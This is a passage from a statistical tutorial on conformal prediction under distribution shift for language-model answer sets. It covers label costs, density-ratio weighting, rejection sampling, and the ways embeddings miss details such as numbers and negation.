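3. In the second domain, c is correct for the same share of B and for everything in A. If A supplies more than a share α of all examples of class c, the threshold must be higher.
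4. A rule without target labels behaves identically in both domains. To cover class c in the second, it must include c in the answer sets for most of A. In the first domain, all of these inclusions are wrong answers.

For example, suppose A makes up 20% of messages, c is correct for another 5% of messages, all in B, and α = 0.1. In the second domain c is correct for 25% of messages, so the rule can miss it on 2.5%. Even if all the misses fall in A, the rule must return c for the rest of A, which is 17.5% of messages. This adds 0.175 unnecessary answers to the average set in the first domain. In general, the excess is at least m(θ − α)/θ, where m is the share of inputs in A and θ is the share of class-c examples that come from A in the second domain. The result also holds for randomized rules.

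This is a worst-case result, so a method without labels may still work on a particular shift, and an assumption that excludes one of the two domains removes the problem. The result also applies only when a class means the same thing in every prompt. The option letters A to D in an exam don't meet this condition, because the questions whose correct answer is C have nothing else in common. The hospital example is more relevant to exam questions and free text.

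Han and colleagues ran their experiments on action recognition and images. They compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, both calibrated on source labels with a 90% target:

| Shift | One threshold: average | One threshold: worst class | Per class: average | Per class: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, 60 actions | 88.1% | 69.9% | 88.1% | 77.2% |
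| Different sensor, 5 actions | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 0.1% |
| Clip art to real images, 65 classes | 98.1% | 19.2% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to real images, 345 classes | 97.2% | 45.6% | 94.5% | 61.7% |

In the third row, average coverage is 98%, but the procedure covers one class less than a fifth of the time. Separate source thresholds fixed most of that problem but had no effect after the change of sensor. In the last row, they helped the worst class, but the average set grew from 4.9 to 13.9 answers and coverage of the weakest tenth of classes fell. The source thresholds alone gave no way to predict which outcome would occur.

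Target labels solve the problem, at a cost that grows with the number of classes. To get every class threshold valid and within ε of the best possible one, at a fixed level of confidence, the user needs

Θ(K ε⁻² log K)

labels in total. The symbol Θ means that this many labels are both sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, up to a constant factor. There are K thresholds to estimate. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving ε takes four times as many labels. The factor log K appears because all K estimates must be right at once. Going from 10 to 100 classes multiplies the total by 20. The upper bound assumes that the scores are not too sparse near each threshold, and the lower bound assumes that the user fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

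The formula gives a growth rate, but Han and colleagues also describe an audit with concrete numbers. It sorts the target scores for each class and sets the threshold at a rank high enough that the chance of under-covering that class is at most δ/(2K), where δ is the allowed chance of failure for the whole procedure. If a class has too few labels for any rank to qualify, its threshold is infinite and it appears in every answer set. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a finite threshold for every class requires at least 57 labels per class for 10 classes (570 in total), 74 for 60 classes (4,440) and 91 for 345 classes (31,395).

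Those thresholds are finite but still conservative. With 79 labels for each of the 60 actions, the audit's answer sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration on target labels, which has no such joint guarantee. With 149 labels per action, they were 2.25 times as large. The totals also assume an equal number of labels from every class, but an example's class is unknown until it is labelled. When Han and colleagues simulated random draws from 345 classes, with the most common class ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite after 31,395 labels.

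### Checking a random sample

Average coverage is much cheaper to check, because the number of labels doesn't depend on the number of classes. The user draws target prompts at random, builds their answer sets with the source threshold, and has experts judge whether each set contains a correct answer. To estimate a coverage of about p to within d, with 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

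For p = 0.9 and d = 0.03 this gives 384.2, so about 385 prompts are enough, whether the log contains fifty thousand prompts or fifty million. A margin of 5 points takes 139 prompts and a margin of 1 point takes 3,458. At the rates in the dataset papers, 385 labels would cost roughly as follows:

| Kind of label | Source of the rate | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a drafted legal item | *KoBLEX* | 12 | $360 |
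| Judgement of one expert-level answer | *ExpertQA* | 89 | $1,330 |
| Clinical rubric | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | 114 | $11,400 |
| Claim-by-claim check of one answer | Niwa and colleagues | not stated | $32,600 |

Wages and tasks differ too much to compare the costs closely, but almost anyone could afford to check short legal answers. Checking long answers costs about ninety times as much, and the user would have to repeat the check for each new domain and whenever the correct answers change.

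The prompts must be a random sample, so thumbs-up ratings don't qualify, however many there are. The 3-point margin also doesn't account for the experts' mistakes. If they misjudge one answer set in ten, in either direction, a true coverage of 90% will appear as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and a larger sample will not correct this.

If coverage turns out to be too low, target labels can also set a new threshold by ordinary split conformal prediction. This requires the score of a correct answer for each prompt, not just a judgement of whether the old answer set contains one. With nine labels, the minimum for a 90% target, coverage varies from one sample of labels to another with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With 385 labels, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points. Measuring the new coverage requires separate labels, because the threshold is chosen so that about 90% of the scores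 used to set it fall below it.

### Assumptions that can replace labels

Without target labels, the user needs an assumption that connects the two domains. If the relationship between prompts and correct answers is the same in both, as under covariate shift, the source labels remain valid, and the user only has to correct for the new mix of prompts with density ratios. Unlabelled prompts can show how the mix has changed and whether the target domain contains kinds of prompts that the source domain lacks, for which the source labels provide no direct evidence. Prompts alone cannot show whether the assumption holds. The two hospitals have identical prompts but different correct answers, so no test on prompts could reveal that the assumption is false.

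Label shift is the opposite assumption, that the distribution of prompts given the correct answer is unchanged. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider it reasonable in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, and describe two ways to restore coverage.

One way is to weight each calibration score by how much more common its correct class is in the target domain. Unlabelled prompts are enough to estimate these weights. In the flu example, the model answers "flu" for 90% of source patients with flu and 40% of those without. If it answers "flu" for 80% of target messages, the share b of target patients with flu must satisfy

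0.9b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.8, so b = 0.8.

Flu made up 40% of source cases, so flu examples get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1/3. The coverage guarantee is exact if the weights are exact, but holds only in the limit of large samples if they are estimated. Under the same assumption, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) constructs confidence intervals for quantities such as the share of each class in the target domain, but the intervals become more conservative as the number of classes grows.

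The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each class using source data, which requires no weights or target data. Since the distribution of scores within each class has not changed, coverage holds for every class and therefore for any mix of classes, even with small samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the prediction sets are usually larger when classes overlap, and that dividing the calibration data among many classes leaves few examples for each.

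Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In the flu example, under label shift, the share of messages that mention fever must lie between 40% and 90%, whatever the share of patients with flu. If 95% of target messages mention fever, label shift cannot be the whole explanation. A share of 80% is consistent with label shift, but equally consistent with covariate shift, as the earlier table shows. When a language model answers questions in a new subject, label shift is usually implausible from the start, because medical questions whose answer is "C" do not resemble biology questions whose answer is "C".

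Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than making no correction. Han and colleagues simulated pure label shift with a 90% coverage target. Depending on the setting, coverage of the worst class was 88.7% to 89.2% with separate source thresholds and 87.9% to 89.0% with a single uncorrected threshold. Reweighting by the density ratio of the inputs, the remedy for covariate shift, lowered worst-class coverage to between 79.9% and 86.5%.

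A weaker assumption is that the target distribution may differ from the source in any way, up to a fixed limit. The user then sets the threshold for the worst case within that limit. If the limit applies to prompts and answers together, a change in the prompts that exceeds it refutes the assumption. A smaller change does not confirm the assumption, since the answers may also have changed. If the limit applies only to the scores of correct answers, even a large change in the prompts does not refute the assumption, because those scores may have stayed the same.

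The last option is to let a model supply the missing answers and to assume that these pseudo-labels are reliable enough. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of false claims, used GPT models to label its whole dataset for about $50, because it judged human labels prohibitively expensive for adding new languages. Without labels, one can still measure how often two models disagree, and when their answers are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because two models that learned the same outdated guideline will make the same mistake. Measuring how often pseudo-labels are right requires correct answers for a random sample, as in the check of 385 prompts.

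## Reweighting the calibration examples

Under covariate shift, the user only has to correct the mix of prompts in the calibration set. In the earlier example, where the share of easy prompts fell from 80% to 20%, each easy calibration prompt should count as a quarter of an example (0.2/0.8) and each hard one as four examples (0.8/0.2). Each of these weights is a density ratio w(x), the probability of prompt x in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain.

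*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed that weighting each calibration score by its density ratio preserves conformal prediction's coverage guarantee under covariate shift.

### The weighted threshold

The model and the score function stay the same, and only the rule for the threshold changes:

1. Find the density ratio of every calibration prompt and of the new prompt.
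2. Divide each ratio by the sum of all n + 1 ratios. The resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Assign each calibration prompt's share to its score. Assign the new prompt's share to a score of infinity, because nobody knows the score of its correct answer.
4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up the shares. The threshold is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.

If every ratio is 1, each share is 1/(n+1) and the rule gives the ordinary threshold. Otherwise, the threshold can differ between new prompts because each has its own ratio.

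Take the nine calibration scores from the first worked example, with α = 0.2. Suppose the five prompts with the lowest scores have density ratios of 0.5, the next two have ratios of 1, and the last two have ratios of 2. The prompts that the model handled badly are therefore more common in the target domain. The shares add up as follows for two new prompts, one with a ratio of 1.5 and one with a ratio of 4:

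| Score | Density ratio | Running total, new prompt 1.5 | Running total, new prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.30 (five scores) | 0.5 each | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| infinite | 1.5 or 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without weights, the threshold was 0.60, and a question whose options had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 got one answer. If that question has a ratio of 1.5, the cumulative weight first reaches 80% at a score of 0.90, so the set grows to three answers. If the ratio is 4, the nine calibration scores account for only 68% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the user gets all four options.

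The threshold is infinite when the new prompt's ratio exceeds α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration ratios. The sum here is 8.5, so the limit is 2.125. With α = 0.1, the limit would drop to 0.94, and even a prompt equally common in both domains would have every option in its prediction set.

The proof resembles the one for exchangeable data. It treats all n + 1 prompts and their correct answers as known, but not which one came from the target domain. If all of them had come from the source domain, their joint probability would be a product of n + 1 source probabilities. Moving example i to the target domain multiplies that product by w(Xᵢ). The chance that example i is the new one is therefore proportional to w(Xᵢ), and equals its share in step 2. By the definition of the threshold, the new score is at or below it with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown score with infinity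 when computing the threshold doesn't affect whether the actual score is at or below it.

Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weighted version has no general upper bound on coverage comparable to 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Coverage can exceed the target by as much as the largest share, which is 32% for the prompt with a ratio of 4.

### Covariate shift and overlap

The guarantee requires covariate shift because the proof multiplies only by w(Xᵢ). If the distribution of correct answers given the prompt also changed, the multiplier would have to include the ratio of the answer's probabilities in the two domains, which can't be estimated from prompts alone. For the two hospitals with identical questions, w(Xᵢ) is always 1, so weighting leaves the threshold unchanged even if their correct answers differ.

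The guarantee also requires overlap, meaning that any kind of prompt that occurs in the target domain must have a positive probability in the source domain. If the doctors ask about a drug that came out after the exam was written, the source probability of that prompt is zero and the ratio is infinite.

A tiny positive source probability satisfies the theorem's condition but may not help the user. Suppose questions about a rare disease make up 10% of target prompts and 0.1% of source prompts, so their density ratio is 100. Density ratios average 1 over the source domain, so n calibration prompts have a total weight of about n. For 90% coverage, the threshold for such a question is finite only if n is at least about 900. Even then, the calibration set will contain only about one of them.

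### Fewer effective examples

Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable, since a few heavy examples can determine it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative, is

(sum of the ratios)² / (sum of the squared ratios).

The effective sample size in the nine-score example is 8.5² / 11.25, or about 6.4. With 1,000 calibration prompts from the easy/hard example, 800 have a ratio of 0.25 and 200 have a ratio of 4, so the effective sample size is about 308. Coverage at a 90% target would vary across calibration sets with a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 equally weighted prompts.

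The guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues is an average over calibration sets and does not limit the shortfall with any one of them. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, prove a limit for m calibration examples whose density ratios never exceed B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate exceeds α by no more than

(√(2B log(4/δ)) + 2C) × √(B/m),

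where C is a fixed constant. The part without C grows in proportion to B, so doubling the largest ratio means collecting four times as many labels to keep it the same. For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, that part is 3 percentage points if B = 1 and 30 points if B = 10. This is a worst-case limit and actual shortfalls may be much smaller. But it assumes that the user knows the ratios exactly, which is rarely true.

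### Getting the ratio from a classifier

The method needs only the density ratio, which is a prompt's probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. A classifier can estimate this ratio directly, whereas estimating the two probabilities separately is impractical because most questions never occur twice. The user mixes source and target prompts, marks each with its domain, and trains a model to predict the domain from the prompt. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability p of coming from the target domain, its odds are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the density ratio times the number of target prompts divided by the number of source prompts. That last factor is the same for every prompt and cancels in step 2, so the odds can serve as weights.

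With equal numbers of prompts from both domains, the ratios in the nine-score example correspond to these probabilities:

| Probability of coming from the target domain | Density ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 |

All of this requires only prompts, not correct answers. But as Barber and colleagues note, correct coverage depends on knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well.

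Estimated ratios that are wrong for the real target domain are correct for some other domain with a different mix of prompts. The procedure achieves its stated coverage in that other domain, and coverage in the real one can be lower by at most the total variation distance between the two domains. That distance is half the average absolute error of the estimated ratios over source prompts, provided the user has scaled them to average 1 and estimated them from separate data.

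Suppose the classifier underestimates the shift, so that the weighted calibration set is 60% hard prompts when the target domain is 80% hard. The distance between the two is 0.2, which reduces the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 70%. Coverage usually falls by less than that. If the threshold covers 96% of easy prompts and 86% of hard ones, coverage is 90% on the weighted calibration set and 88% in the target domain.

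Unlabelled prompts alone cannot guarantee that the ratios are accurate enough. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that without prior knowledge of the covariate shift, such as the density ratio itself, any prediction set with guaranteed coverage for a numerical outcome would be infinitely large with high probability. A method that estimates the ratio must therefore assume something about it, for example that it changes smoothly between similar prompts, or settle for approximate coverage.

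### Text that gives away its domain

The ratio is especially hard to estimate for text, because a classifier can often identify the domain from a few words. For example, exam questions contain phrases like "which of the following", and doctors' notes are full of abbreviations. The classifier then assigns a target-domain probability close to 0 to nearly all source prompts and close to 1 to nearly all target prompts.

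Suppose a classifier gives 990 of 1,000 source prompts a 0.001 probability of coming from the target domain, and the other ten a probability of 0.5. The 990 prompts have a combined weight of about 1 and the ten have a combined weight of 10, so the effective sample size is 12. A typical target prompt with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 99, which is 90% of the total when its own weight is included, so its threshold is infinite for any coverage target above 10%.

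A classifier can produce such numbers for several reasons. It may have memorised its training prompts, in which case the extreme probabilities are wrong and the user should compute the ratios on prompts the classifier was not trained on. Or the domains may differ so much in subject matter that the source labels are uninformative. Often, though, the words that distinguish the domains are unrelated to the language model's mistakes. A question about drug dosage may be equally difficult with or without abbreviations, and weighting by writing style then reduces the effective number of calibration examples for no benefit.

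The remedy is to compare the domains on fewer features. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case in which hospital A has labelled patient records and hospital B has none. If the two patient populations differ only in the share who have a certain yes/no characteristic, the density ratio depends on that characteristic alone. Hospital B then needs to report only the share of its patients who have that characteristic.

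For prompts, the characteristic could be the topic. If cardiology makes up 10% of source prompts and 30% of target prompts, every cardiology prompt gets a ratio of 3. This ratio is correct only if cardiology prompts in the two domains don't differ in ways that affect the scores of correct answers. Most language applications instead use embeddings, vectors that represent a prompt's meaning in more detail than a topic label.

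### Discarding examples at random

With rejection sampling, the user turns the density ratios into probabilities of keeping each calibration example. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use it as follows:

1. Choose a number b at least as large as the largest density ratio.
2. Keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/b and discard it otherwise. The remaining examples are a random sample from the target distribution, complete with labels.
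3. For each possible threshold, count the remaining examples whose answer set misses the correct answer, and compute an upper confidence limit for the failure rate.
4. Use the strictest threshold whose upper limit is at most α.

As in the guarantee of Quach and colleagues, coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ. The method discards some examples, keeping on average m/b of the m labeled ones. In the nine-score example, b must be at least 4 because the new prompt has that ratio, so about two of the nine examples would remain. A 90% target with 95% confidence requires at least 29 remaining examples, even if the answer sets cover every one of them. If the largest ratio is 100, keeping 29 examples takes about 2,900 labels.

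Park and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the ratios. They sort prompts into ten bins by the domain classifier's output, count the source and target prompts in each bin, and use these counts to compute lower and upper limits for the bin's ratio. They then assume the worst case within these limits by giving the upper limit to examples that the answer set misses and the lower limit to examples that it covers. The method also assumes that the source and target distributions are smooth enough for one ratio to describe a whole bin.

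Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply this approach to language models. They aim to choose an instruction for the model, such as "You are a helpful chatbot", that keeps harmful output below a limit. They estimate the ratios as Park and colleagues do, take the midpoint of each interval, and apply rejection sampling. They use the remaining examples to compute an upper limit for the whole distribution of losses, and raise it to allow for error in the ratios. Because the limit applies to the whole distribution, it also gives limits for measures such as the average toxicity of the worst 15% of responses.

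In their test of a domain change, the source domain was ordinary chat, with 40,000 scored examples. The target domain was 38,961 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. A separate program scored toxicity, and the classifier that estimated the ratios worked on embeddings of the text. The results for median toxicity were:

| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Upper limit from source data, no correction | 0.00078 |
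| Upper limit with correction for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out target prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected limit was slightly too low. The corrected limit was high enough, but it was almost 19 times the measured value. Zollo and colleagues argue that the corrected limit is still useful because it would satisfy a tolerance of 0.025.

The test also favoured the method because the same scoring program judged the responses in both domains. The distribution of toxicity for a given prompt therefore could not change, and covariate shift held by design. This is not guaranteed when human experts in a new field define what counts as correct. The experiment shows that rejection sampling can produce a valid limit on text, but it gives little evidence of how large answer sets would be, because it measured toxicity and not the coverage of such sets.

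Park and colleagues did measure set sizes, but on images. They set a 90% target and a very strict δ of 0.00001. The calibration sets had 50,000 images for the first three targets in this table and 20,000 for the last. Each entry gives average coverage, followed by the average number of labels per set:

| Target images | No correction for shift | Weighted conformal prediction | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with intervals |
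|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings (345 classes) | 93.1%, 5.9 | 90.3%, 3.8 | 91.2%, 4.3 | 93.3%, 6.1 |
| Sketches (345 classes) | 85.8%, 13.1 | 88.4%, 18.6 | 90.3%, 28.2 | 92.2%, 40.3 |
| Infographics (345 classes) | 63.7%, 36.4 | 88.6%, 165.1 | 91.5%, 202.6 | 92.2%, 216.4 |
| Corrupted photographs (1,000 classes) | 87.3%, 9.3 | 88.9%, 67.0 | 100%, 1,000 | 93.9%, 35.8 |

Weighted conformal prediction recovered most of the lost coverage on infographics, but the average set grew from 36 to 165 labels. The image classifier was wrong on 71% of infographics, so no weights could have produced small sets with 90% coverage. On corrupted photographs, rejection sampling without intervals returned all 1,000 labels for every image. Park and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated ratios. Sorting the ratios into bins fixed the problem, although the binned version without intervals narrowly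 missed the target on three of the drawing and painting styles.

Some of the extra size of the prediction sets comes from rejection sampling, which discards calibration examples. In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) keep all the examples and weight their losses directly, while still aiming for a guarantee that holds with high probability. On a synthetic fraud detection task and an image task, they report consistently less conservative results than with rejection sampling, including smaller prediction sets.

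### Relying less on the estimated ratio

Doubly robust methods, such as the one in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, add a second estimate that can compensate for errors in the first. Besides the density ratio, they predict from the prompt how likely a given threshold is to cover the correct answer. The estimate of target coverage has two parts:

average prediction over target prompts + weighted average, over calibration prompts, of (actual outcome − prediction).

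The earlier threshold covers 95% of easy prompts and 70% of hard ones, so its true coverage is 75% in a target domain where 80% of prompts are hard. Suppose the predicted coverage is 95% for easy prompts and 80% for hard ones, which is too high for the hard prompts, and the weights make the calibration set only 60% hard. Weighting alone would estimate coverage at 80%, and the predictions alone would give 83%. The combined estimate is 83% + 0.6 × (70% − 80%) = 77%. Its 2-point error is the product of the 0.2 error in the share of hard prompts and the 10-point error in their predicted coverage. The error would be zero if either the predictions or the weights were exactly right.

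The user then picks the threshold whose estimated coverage meets the target. This protection requires giving up the exact guarantee for small samples, because coverage reaches the target only as the amount of data grows. If both estimates are poor, as they may be for prompts unlike anything in the source domain, the product of their errors is no longer small.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, avoid estimating the ratio altogether. They learn a threshold h(x) that varies with the prompt by minimising

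pinball loss + λ × E_source[(βh(X) − w(X))²].

Pinball loss is a penalty whose minimum lies at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores. The second term pulls the threshold function, scaled by a learned number β, towards the density ratio, and λ determines how strongly. The ratio w is unknown, but the square can be expanded into three parts:

- β²h² needs only source prompts.
- −2βwh, averaged over the source domain, equals −2βh averaged over the target domain, because that is exactly what weighting by w does. It needs only target prompts.
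- w² doesn't depend on h or β, so the minimisation can ignore it.

To see how this leads to coverage, take the pinball loss on its own. At its minimum, a small change to h in the direction of any allowed function g must not reduce the loss. This condition works out as

E_source[g(X) × 1{S ≤ h(X)}] = (1 − α) × E_source[g(X)],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the density ratio is one of the allowed functions, set g = w. The left side becomes coverage in the target domain and the right side becomes 1 − α. With unlimited data, the added penalty can only raise coverage.

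If the density ratio is not among the allowed functions, coverage can fall short by up to the root mean square difference between the ratio and its closest approximation among them. Allowing more functions reduces this difference but makes overfitting more likely. Joshi and colleagues also bound the error from limited data, but the bound contains constants that depend on the unknown distributions. Users therefore get approximate coverage, without a guarantee for their particular calibration set.

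They report that the method outperformed existing ones on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on two kinds of data without language, crime statistics and microscope images of cells. The cell images came from 14 laboratory experiments, each of which served in turn as the target domain. On these images, the method's average distance from a 90% coverage target was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the doubly robust method, 4.0 for weighted conformal prediction and 5.4 for standard calibration. Set sizes were similar. Weighting alone thus removed about a quarter of the error of standard calibration, and the doubly robust method removed about half.

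### Limiting the largest weights

Weighting by classifier odds works well when the inputs are simple and the domains overlap. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input numbers. After an artificial shift, standard intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes against a 90% target. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with ratios estimated by either of two classifiers. With weighting, coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, about as much as it would with a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size.

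Logistic regression had an advantage in this test because Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift with a formula of exactly the kind it can learn. The more flexible classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a point a probability of exactly 1 of coming from the target domain, which makes the ratio infinite. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The resulting intervals still varied more in length, and some were much longer.

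Such a limit stabilises the weights but biases them. In the nine-score example, capping the ratios at 1 raises the effective sample size from 6.4 to 8.0 and gives the prompt with a ratio of 4 a finite threshold of 0.90. But the cap also removes 2 of the 8.5 units of calibration weight (24%), all from the two prompts on which the model did worst.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes correcting this bias by learning clipped ratios and then aiming for higher coverage than the user requested. For example, if clipping removes 3% of the target domain's probability, the procedure might miss the correct answer on all of that 3%, so aiming for about 93% under the clipped ratios is enough to guarantee 90%. If clipping removes more than α, as in the nine-score example, no finite threshold can guarantee the requested coverage.

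The guarantee applies to the particular calibration set, and the number of labels it requires doesn't become very large when a few ratios are extreme. But the extra coverage is averaged over the whole distribution, so prompts whose ratios were never clipped also get larger answer sets. Learning the clipped ratios is in general a nonconvex optimisation problem, so the search may not find the best solution.

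Kernel mean matching is another way to get stable weights. It weights the calibration examples so that the source prompts resemble the target prompts on average. If 30% of target prompts mention a dosage and only 10% of source prompts do, the weights must raise the source figure to 30%, while also matching many other features. These features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two prompts are. The user can also set a maximum weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) combines a selective form of this matching with conformal prediction. The user doesn't have to trust a classifier's odds, but must choose a kernel that captures the differences relevant to the model's errors.

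More accurate weights cannot make up for a lack of overlap between the calibration data and the new domain. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, where the task was to predict a number such as the strength of concrete. The most severe shifts included concrete that was older, and ships that were faster, than any in the source data. Under these shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval covered only 40% to 75% of outcomes on average, against a target of 95%. The twelfth, weighted conformal prediction, returned an infinite interval for 85% of the points. This happened just as often with exact density ratios as with estimated ones, so Lawal and colleagues attribute it to the small effective sample size rather than to estimation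 error. Where the intervals were finite, coverage was close to 95% overall but only 67% on the concrete data.

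## Measuring similarity between prompts with embeddings

A separate, usually smaller, language model computes the embeddings. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby embeddings. For example, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns every prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

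Embeddings can make density ratios easier to estimate. A doctor's note and an exam question about the same dosage may share few words but have similar embeddings, so a domain classifier that uses embeddings is less able to separate them by writing style. But weights based on these ratios help only if prompts with nearby embeddings are about equally difficult for the language model.

### What embeddings keep and lose

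The best evidence on what embedding similarity captures comes from routing, the task of choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. Many routers look up how well each model did on earlier prompts with nearby embeddings. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examined what these neighbouring prompts have in common. In RouterBench, a collection of 34,771 prompts from seven benchmarks, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from the same benchmark, and in a second collection, SPROUT, 97.3% did. The embeddings reflected difficulty, measured by how many models answered well, less strongly. Within a topic, neighbours were closer in difficulty than randomly chosen prompts, but on RouterBench the difference was small.

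On familiar tasks, embedding distance is often a good enough measure of similarity. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that the distance between two prompts has a correlation of −0.815 to −0.875 with how closely models' performance on one matches their performance on the other. Nearby prompts therefore tend to suit the same models.

The pattern is less useful for a new kind of task, where a prompt still has nearest neighbours even if none of them is informative. Torti and colleagues removed all prompts from one benchmark and looked for their nearest neighbours in the remaining benchmarks. On average, a single other benchmark supplied 78% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT, but it was rarely the one that best predicted which models would do well. Choosing a model by its record on these neighbours worked no better than always using the best single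 model.

Predicting success on individual prompts is also difficult. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that, on five benchmarks, trained routers ranked models hardly any better than a simple average over nearest neighbours. It suggests that these methods all have difficulty predicting correctness from fixed embeddings.

Some details that determine the correct answer barely affect an embedding. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an answer that mentions a 20% stake should have an embedding closer to the question's than one that mentions a 5% stake. Across all models and many number formats, the correct answer was closer only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the original whole-number questions,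 all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 50.6%. The test measures distances, so a classifier trained on the embeddings might still recover some information about the numbers.

Embedding models also have trouble with negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested them on controlled edits to sentences and found that they had the most trouble when an edit negated a statement or replaced a word with its opposite. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose models failed a simple example with negation. The questions "Which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?" could therefore have very similar embeddings, although no drug is a correct answer to both.

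Two prompts can also have similar embeddings but differ greatly in difficulty. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), PhD students made small edits to 279 competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle must now present second, so the answer is 1/36.

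When Huang and colleagues searched for the original problem closest to each edited one, the correct original almost always ranked first (the mean reciprocal rank was 0.986, where 1 means it always does). But accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 78% on the edited problems for OpenAI's o1-mini, and from 67% to 39% for GPT-4o. A calibration set of originals would have looked highly relevant to the edited problems, but it would have made the models appear much more reliable on them than they were.

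### How covariate shift can disappear

These losses matter for the coverage guarantee because weighting requires covariate shift, and covariate shift between two sets of prompts need not survive the move to embeddings. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, derive this for any representation that can map different inputs to the same point. For the score S of the correct answer and prompts x that share an embedding z, their formula becomes

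Pr_target(S ≤ q | z) = Σₓ Pr(S ≤ q | x) × Pr_target(x | z).

Under covariate shift, the first factor is the same in both domains, but the second, the mix of prompts that share the embedding, can change.

In the easy/hard example, an embedding that does not separate the two kinds of prompt makes the domains look identical. Every density ratio is 1, so weighting leaves the threshold unchanged and coverage still falls from 90% to 75%. The user would conclude from the embeddings that no shift had occurred. With the full prompts and the correct ratios, weighting would have restored coverage.

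Embedding models seldom give two different prompts exactly the same embedding, so the covariate shift assumption usually still holds in the strict sense. But many models place prompts that differ only in "5 mg" versus "50 mg" so close together that a classifier trained on a few thousand prompts cannot use the difference, and a distance-based method treats the prompts as nearly interchangeable.

An embedding only needs to keep the information that affects the scores of correct answers, so losing a prompt's writing style may be harmless, while losing a dosage is risky. If all prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores, changing the mix of those prompts doesn't affect that distribution. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) connects this kind of condition to statistical sufficiency, the idea that a summary can keep everything relevant to a question.

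Unlabelled data may not show which details were safe to drop. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each input has two numerical features, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. A representation that keeps either feature alone looks the same in both domains and can predict every source label. In the target domain, the rule learned from source labels is always right if the representation kept the second feature and always wrong if it kept the first.

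### One threshold for the whole target domain

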